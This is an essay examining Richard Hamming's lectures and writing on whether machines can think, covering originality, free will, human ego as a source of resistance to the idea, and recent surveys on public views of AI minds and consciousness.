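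AI has since produced mathematics far more valuable than the triangle proof. In November 2026 an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) explained that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof-checking program Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had understood it.

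By Hamming's definition, even this theorem is only psychologically novel. Lean's certificate confirms that it follows from premises mathematicians already accepted, and the same would be true if a person had found it. Someone can therefore still deny that machines are original in the logical sense, but they must also deny that human mathematicians are original when they prove theorems. A machine's proof that depended on a fruitful new definition would be closer to Hamming's choice of a distance, and a better test.

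### The subconscious

According to the slides, Hamming also said that creativity is less like a light bulb going on than a deliberate process, "much of it subconscious". In Chapter 25, he describes how a person notices a problem, refines it, thinks hard about it for a long time and perhaps gives up for a while before the solution is "suddenly there". His own method was to think seriously about nothing else for days or weeks, so that his subconscious had only that problem to work on.

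Hamming often described the mind in terms borrowed from machines. His colleague John Tukey could recall relevant facts that he missed, and Hamming put this down to Tukey's better "information retrieval system", with more "hooks" on each piece of knowledge. He wrote that we are "the sum total of our habits, and nothing more", but he also told his readers to change their habits. Samuel's program shows how the two ideas could be consistent, since its style of play depended on its weights and it had a procedure for changing them.

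But Hamming also suspected that some human knowledge can't be put into words, and so can't be turned into instructions. In chapter 6 he supports this with expert systems, programs built from rules that human experts state. Experts seem to rely on patterns laid down over about ten years of work, and they can report only the conscious part of what they do. He remarks that when chess players say they examine perhaps 50 to 100 positions before a move, they are reporting only "what they think they think".

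This is a reason to doubt that anyone could write down all of human thought as rules, but not a reason to think that the subconscious isn't mechanical. A process can follow physical laws even if nobody can describe it. Programs can also learn skills that nobody has spelled out for them, as a student pointed out on 13 April, citing neural networks that learn to control an aircraft.

### Free will and randomness

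Hamming also discussed an old argument that free will is a myth, because a given person in given circumstances can do only what they in fact do. He thought the argument sounded cogent but went against a deeply held belief, and he could think of no satisfactory experiment to settle it. An experimenter would have to put the same person in exactly the same situation twice, but the second time the person would remember the first. Even if the memory could be removed and the person chose differently, the difference might be due to chance. Turing had likewise thought that free will might be an illusion, or might be real but impossible to detect in behaviour, and he did not know how anyone could decide.

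Hamming added that people switch between the two positions. We are reluctant to give up free will for ourselves, he wrote, but "often willing to deny it to others". For example, a teacher has to believe that the right words would make a student understand, and parents treat their children similarly. People who want to reduce crime by improving a neighbourhood assume that its residents will then behave differently.

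These examples are less inconsistent than he thought. Many philosophers hold that a free choice can have causes, as long as those causes work through the person's own reasons. A student who accepts a proof because the teacher explained it well hasn't lost any freedom. The crime example is weaker still, since a change in the surroundings can lower the crime rate without determining what any one resident does. Hamming's charge of inconsistency applies only to people who think a free choice must have no outside causes.

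Some people hope that randomness keeps human thought from being purely mechanical. Hamming asked where a random source could come from "except the material world of molecules", which is where his dilemma about awareness and matter began. His reply is incomplete, because on the usual reading of quantum mechanics some material events have no cause that fixes their outcome. But such events wouldn't help. If a chance event in my brain makes me turn left, I have no more chosen to turn left than if a fixed cause had made me do it. Turing considered attaching a roulette wheel or some radium to a computer and concluded that this would not solve the main problem, how to program the machine to think.

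Randomness is more useful when something selects from the results. Hamming retold the story of the monkeys who hit typewriter keys at random and eventually type every book in the British Museum. Some people conclude from this that a random source contains all knowledge. He accepted the logic but said the wait is too long and that we can't always recognise information when we see it. On a typewriter with 50 keys, a particular line of 60 characters would take about $10^{102}$ attempts on average. In his version of Samuel's procedure, by contrast, the machine makes small changes to a program that already plays, and a few games are enough to show which changes to keep.

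On 13 April, a student argued that we know the outcome when machines make other machines, but not when humans have a baby. Hamming replied that we can program machines to be random, but have usually programmed them to do exactly what we want.

### A child, an adult and a computer multiply

Near the end of chapter 7, Hamming suggested that thinking might depend on how something is done. When he watched a child learning to multiply two three-digit numbers, he felt that the child was thinking. When he did the same multiplication himself, it felt more like "conditioned responses". When a computer did it, he did not feel that it was thinking at all. All three get the same answer, so the answer can't explain the difference. Hamming thought that confusing what is done with how it is done might cause much of the trouble in discussions of AI.

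This is in tension with what he had said about checkers and geometry, where he pointed to what the programs achieved and challenged his readers to say how their own learning or originality was different. If the way something is done matters, they can answer that adjusting the weights in a sum is the wrong way, even if it produces good checkers. They would still have to explain what the right way is, and Hamming's example gives them only his feelings about the three cases. Saying that the computer follows a fixed procedure doesn't help, because the child follows one too, probably more carefully than Hamming did.

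The child is still learning, while the adult and the computer use a method that no longer changes. Hamming did not mention this difference, but it fits all three cases. By that standard, Samuel's program is like the child while it adjusts its weights and like the adult once somebody has frozen them. The multiplication example would then support what Hamming said about checkers and count only against programs that don't learn.

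Another possible difference is conscious effort, which the child makes and the practised adult mostly doesn't. But Hamming believed the decisive step in a discovery often happens in the subconscious. His example was the chemist August Kekulé, whose dream of snakes biting their own tails suggested the ring structure of carbon compounds. If thinking requires conscious effort, Kekulé wasn't thinking when the idea came to him, and an expert who sees at once what to do isn't thinking either.

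## Why did he think people resist the idea, and why did he leave the answer to his students?

Opening his first AI session on 7 April 1995, Hamming told the class that the underlying problem with "Can machines think?" was "your personal ego". His students knew that machines calculated faster, cost less and never got bored, and they did not like to feel inferior to something people had built. At the end of chapter 7 he wrote that we want to believe machines can think, because they could then help us so much with mental work, but we also want not to believe it, so that we can go on feeling important. He asked what would become of doctors if programs did their job much better, and "by extension where would we be left?"

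### Ego and religion

Others had blamed pride before Hamming did. In 1950 Turing described what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. He expected it mostly from intellectuals, who value thinking most, and he thought they needed consolation more than a refutation. Chace (1984), a professor of English, told Stanford alumni in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* that Darwin, Marx and Freud had each damaged human self-esteem and that the computer was now doing the same.

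Hamming's other explanation was religion. In chapter 6 he cites the Bible's statement that God made man in His image. If we can make machines in our own image, he writes, we are in some sense God's equal, "and this is a bit embarrassing". In chapter 8 he says that people in these discussions were usually sure they were more than machines but could give no real argument for it without appealing to their religion, which they were reluctant to do in front of foreign students of other faiths.

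Religious belief does not have to lead to this conclusion. Turing argued that if God creates souls, building a machine fit to receive one takes over no more of God's power than having a child does. *God or the Machine* (2026) did find that more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI, in surveys of 1,021 people in Chile and 411 religious people in the United States. But the surveys measured anxiety and a sense of threat rather than disbelief, and someone might fear AI because they believe it can think.

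Having a motive for a belief also does not make the belief false. If someone would deny that machines think regardless of the evidence, their denial is not evidence about machines, but any argument they give still needs an answer. People also had other reasons for doubt. Turing thought that people generalised from the machines they had seen, each of which did only one narrow job. Hamming himself wrote that AI researchers had "always made extravagant claims", and gave the example of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1958 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. A student in 1995 who knew that record could have been sceptical because of it rather than out of vanity.

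### The engineer's definition

Hamming thought that people who believe in an essential difference between humans and machines are forced to define thinking as whatever machines cannot do. The Jesuit-trained engineer at Bell Labs openly defined it that way, and Hamming gave him credit for honesty, since most people hide the same definition "behind a facade of words".

The definition has odd consequences. Let $H$ be everything people can do and $M$ everything machines can do. The engineer's "thinking" is then

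$$T = H \setminus M$$

that is, whatever is in $H$ but not in $M$. No machine can ever do anything in $T$, so "machines cannot think" is true by definition and tells us nothing about machines. Every new program that does something people do makes $T$ smaller. Long multiplication counted as thinking until someone built a calculator, even though people still do it the same way. If machines ever did everything people do, $T$ would be empty and the definition would imply that people don't think either.

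The engineer could reply that by "cannot" he meant "could never, however good the machine". Then $T$ would no longer change with each invention, but nobody would know what is in it, and the engineer couldn't be sure that he himself was thinking.

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, who surveyed attitudes to intelligent machines around 1960, suggested a way to avoid this. He treated intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions and placed both people and machines on it. A person can then be far ahead of a machine in one respect and behind it in another, and nobody has to draw a line that puts all people on one side.

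### Why a working program looks like rote

Hamming called it a paradox that some people set machines a fair test and then change their minds when a program passes it. Once a program exists, they see what it does as "nothing other than a rote routine", even if it uses random numbers, so no program can ever convince them. Chace quotes Douglas Hofstadter's joke that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, also observed that each time a computer managed something new, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking.

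Critics are sometimes right to change their minds about whether a task requires thinking, and Hamming himself was willing to discount a program because of how it worked. He said people once believed "beyond any doubt" that chess required thinking. When programs began to play well by examining millions of positions a second, people could conclude either that the programs were thinking or that chess can be played without thinking. Hamming leaned towards the second. He wrote that such programs often solve the problem "by volume of computations" rather than by insight, and he complained that researchers who had taken up games to study human thought now only wanted to win. In chapter 6 he also set aside ordinary tic-tac-toe because it has a known strategy, and wrote that games of that kind "simply are not exhibiting thinking—so we believe at the moment".

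Hamming objected to discounting a program merely because somebody could write down how it worked. By that standard, a complete description of the brain would show that people do not think. A critic needs to say what is wrong with the particular steps a program takes. In chess, for example, the critic can say that the program searches far more positions than any person could and understands none of them. That is at least an argument, although the critic still has to explain what it means to understand a position.

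### Do people now believe that AI has a mind?

Recent surveys suggest that people accept machine thinking more readily than Hamming's account would predict. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) asked 529 people to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities. They rated its capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults, and its capacity for experience above only that of robots. Ratings did not differ between participants who had read a news story describing the system in human terms and those who had read one describing it as computation. This result counts slightly against the rote paradox, though reading a computational metaphor is not the same as seeing the steps of a program.

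People are much more doubtful about consciousness. In five experiments, *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* asked 3,455 participants to imagine future systems that nobody could tell apart from humans. On average, participants thought these systems were about as conscious as an ant. They gave higher ratings when experts said the system was conscious, when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain, when it had a body, and when they had formed an emotional connection with it.

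However, most people do not rule out conscious AI in the future. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, a 60% chance that one would by 2100, and a 25% chance that none ever would. The researchers' medians were 1%, 70% and 10%. Most of the public also thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task in the survey for which most researchers agreed.

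Hamming could say that people are still protecting their egos, but with a claim that is easier to defend. Chace did something similar in 1984. He expected AI to imitate many human techniques, even some he felt sure it never would, so he looked for what is special about people in their mortal bodies, their endless thinking about their own thinking, and their daydreaming and wasted time. But people also have a good reason to treat the two questions differently, because a program's performance is better evidence that it thinks than that it feels. The higher ratings for a copied brain suggest that at least some participants were reasoning from similarity to humans, and not just protecting their pride. The effect of emotional connection is harder to defend as reasoning.

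### Pacemakers and traffic lights

In Chapter 8, Hamming answers objections he heard from students year after year. He asked students who said they would not want their lives to depend on a machine whether they were against pacemakers. He added that pilots of modern aircraft depend on computers to keep the plane stable, and that hospital computers monitor patients' vital signs and alert a nurse long before a person would notice a problem. He asked those who did not want machines to control their lives whether they objected to traffic lights.

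Both replies refute the objection as the student put it, because one accepted case disproves "never", but they do not answer a more careful version. A driver who accepts a traffic light, which follows a schedule that engineers chose and can change, might still refuse to be governed by a machine that set its own goals. The replies also do not address whether machines think, since nobody supposes that a pacemaker has to think to keep a heart beating at the right rate.

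To the claim that machines can never do what humans can, Hamming answered that machines can do things no human can. This doesn't help much, because the same is true of a crane. He then asked a better question. For any clearly specified task that machines apparently can't do now, how sure is the student that they will not one day do it better than people? But he added in brackets that perhaps "clearly specified" means you can write a program for the task. That would be the engineer's trick in reverse. The student couldn't win, because a program could do any task the student managed to specify, and any other task wouldn't count.

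The bracketed suggestion is wrong, because a task can be clear even when no program can do it. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. As far as anyone knows, people can't do this either, so the example doesn't show that people are superior to machines. It does show that the meaning of "specified" doesn't settle Hamming's question.

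Hamming would probably have said in his defence that he was trying to remove a handicap to his students' careers. He asked how relevant the supposed differences between people and machines were to their work, and complained that experts cling to their superiority "rather than try to find places where machines can improve matters". The pacemaker is a good example for that purpose, because it shows a reluctant officer that refusing to depend on machines can kill people.

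But it also weakens his reason for raising the question. He had said that leaders who believe computers cannot think will be slow to use them. Yet people depend on pacemakers and traffic lights without believing that either can think, so an officer could completely doubt that machines can think and still be quick to buy computers. His worry makes more sense for intellectual work. Someone who is certain that diagnosis requires thought, and that machines can't think, may never try a diagnostic program.

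### Nine observations and no answer

Hamming wrote in chapter 6 that most students start out against AI and a few in favour, and that both groups must try to undo their biases, since either bias could lead a future leader into failure. In chapter 8 he said he did not care what his readers believed as long as they had good reasons and could explain them clearly. He said his task was "to make you think on this awkward topic, and not to give any answers". He also had no answer to give, and had ended chapter 7 by admitting that "we simply do not know what we are talking about", because nobody had defined the words.

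He gave his readers nine observations to discuss with themselves or with friends. The first is that programmers' stupidity may be the only reason computers have not thought yet, and the second is that wanting machines to think does not mean that they can. In the seventh, he asks readers what evidence would convince them that they are wrong, whatever their opinion. The other six briefly recall Samuel's program, the triangle proof, the shortest program that could think, the two kinds of novelty, and his suggestions that thinking may be a matter of degree and may depend on how something is done.

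That question is the most useful of the nine because it is hard for both sides to answer. The engineer would have to answer that no evidence could change his mind, since he had made his claim true by definition. A believer in hard AI who relies on the first observation has a similar problem, because he can blame every failure on the programmers. He might give a real answer by saying that he would change his mind if someone found a clearly specified task that people can do and proved that no program can do it.

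The question also helps with the rote paradox, because someone who writes down a test before seeing the program can't so easily decide afterwards that the test was too easy. They should also write down which methods would not count, such as looking up stored answers, or a program could pass in a way that made the test worthless. The question helps less with self-awareness, because Hamming knew of no satisfactory test for it. An honest person may have to answer that they don't know what evidence would change their mind.

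He also advised people to state their beliefs precisely, criticise them severely, and argue back and forth with themselves until they knew what they believed and why. He said that the surer you are of one side, "the more you should probably argue the ...". This is good advice for finding weak arguments, but it gives no point at which to stop. A person who has argued both sides well may still have good reason to be sure of one.

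### The debate of 13 April

According to the slides for the third session, for example, one student said that the better question was whether we want machines to think. The student answered no, because they would become as unreliable as people, and said that we want to control machines and not allow them to think. Hamming called this a very good point, but replied that the goal of AI was for machines to do what we cannot, and asked whether they could in the long run.

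That reply returns to what machines can do, but the student had asked what they should do. The student had not made the heads-in-the-sand mistake of concluding that thinking machines are impossible because they would be unwelcome. Worrying about how to control them makes sense only if they are possible. The weak part of the student's argument is the assumption that thinking makes machines unreliable. People make mistakes partly because they get tired and forget things, and a thinking machine might do neither.

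Another student asked whether computers really think or only simulate thinking, and suggested that a chess master might think on a different level from a chess program. The answer depends on whether thinking is more like a storm, which gets nobody wet when simulated, or like multiplication, which still gives the right product. Hamming's joke about classes that only simulate intelligence doesn't settle the question. A student who merely repeats the teacher's phrases will fail on a new problem, but the harder case is a machine that gets everything right.

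The last student on the slides asked what would stop a computer from learning to write its own programs, and whether it might then evolve much faster than we did. The slides include no reply. Programs now do write programs, which weakens the debate's opening objection that it takes a thinking individual to write one. The objector can still say that people wrote the first program in the chain, but another student had already seen the difficulty with that kind of answer. This student had defined thinking as the ability to deviate from one's programming, but wondered whether a computer's deviation would itself have been programmed, and then whether the same might be true of people "at a deeper level".

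### Was he neutral?

The slides attach replies from Hamming to six of the 23 contributions. In all six, he challenges someone who had doubts about machines or did not want them to think. At least five students said that machines can think, at least within limits, and the slides show him challenging none of them. One student said that "human arrogance" was driving the question, much as Hamming had told the class six days earlier. The slides are only a later paraphrase, so he may have pressed the other side in remarks that nobody wrote down. But the book's replies to stock objections also all answer people who are against machines, and it has no matching set for enthusiasts. The counterpart that the slides add to his second observation, that wanting machines not to think doesn't mean they can't, is also aimed at sceptics.

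His own rule partly explains why he argued for machines, since a teacher who wants students to hear the other side has to make that case if most of the class starts out hostile. He also gave the sceptics points they could use. He warned readers about wishful thinking, said that many AI experts "make obviously false claims", and suggested that the hard AI people might be wrong to look only at results.

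He was much less neutral about using computers. In chapter 7 he says that AI interests him as what a human and a machine can do together, rather than as a competition between them. In chapter 8 he blames the supposed conflict on "all too human egos". He follows the discussion of thinking with a second one, on future applications of computers in each reader's own field. He found that people mostly described applications that already existed, and wondered whether they would be less inhibited if he asked about someone else's field.
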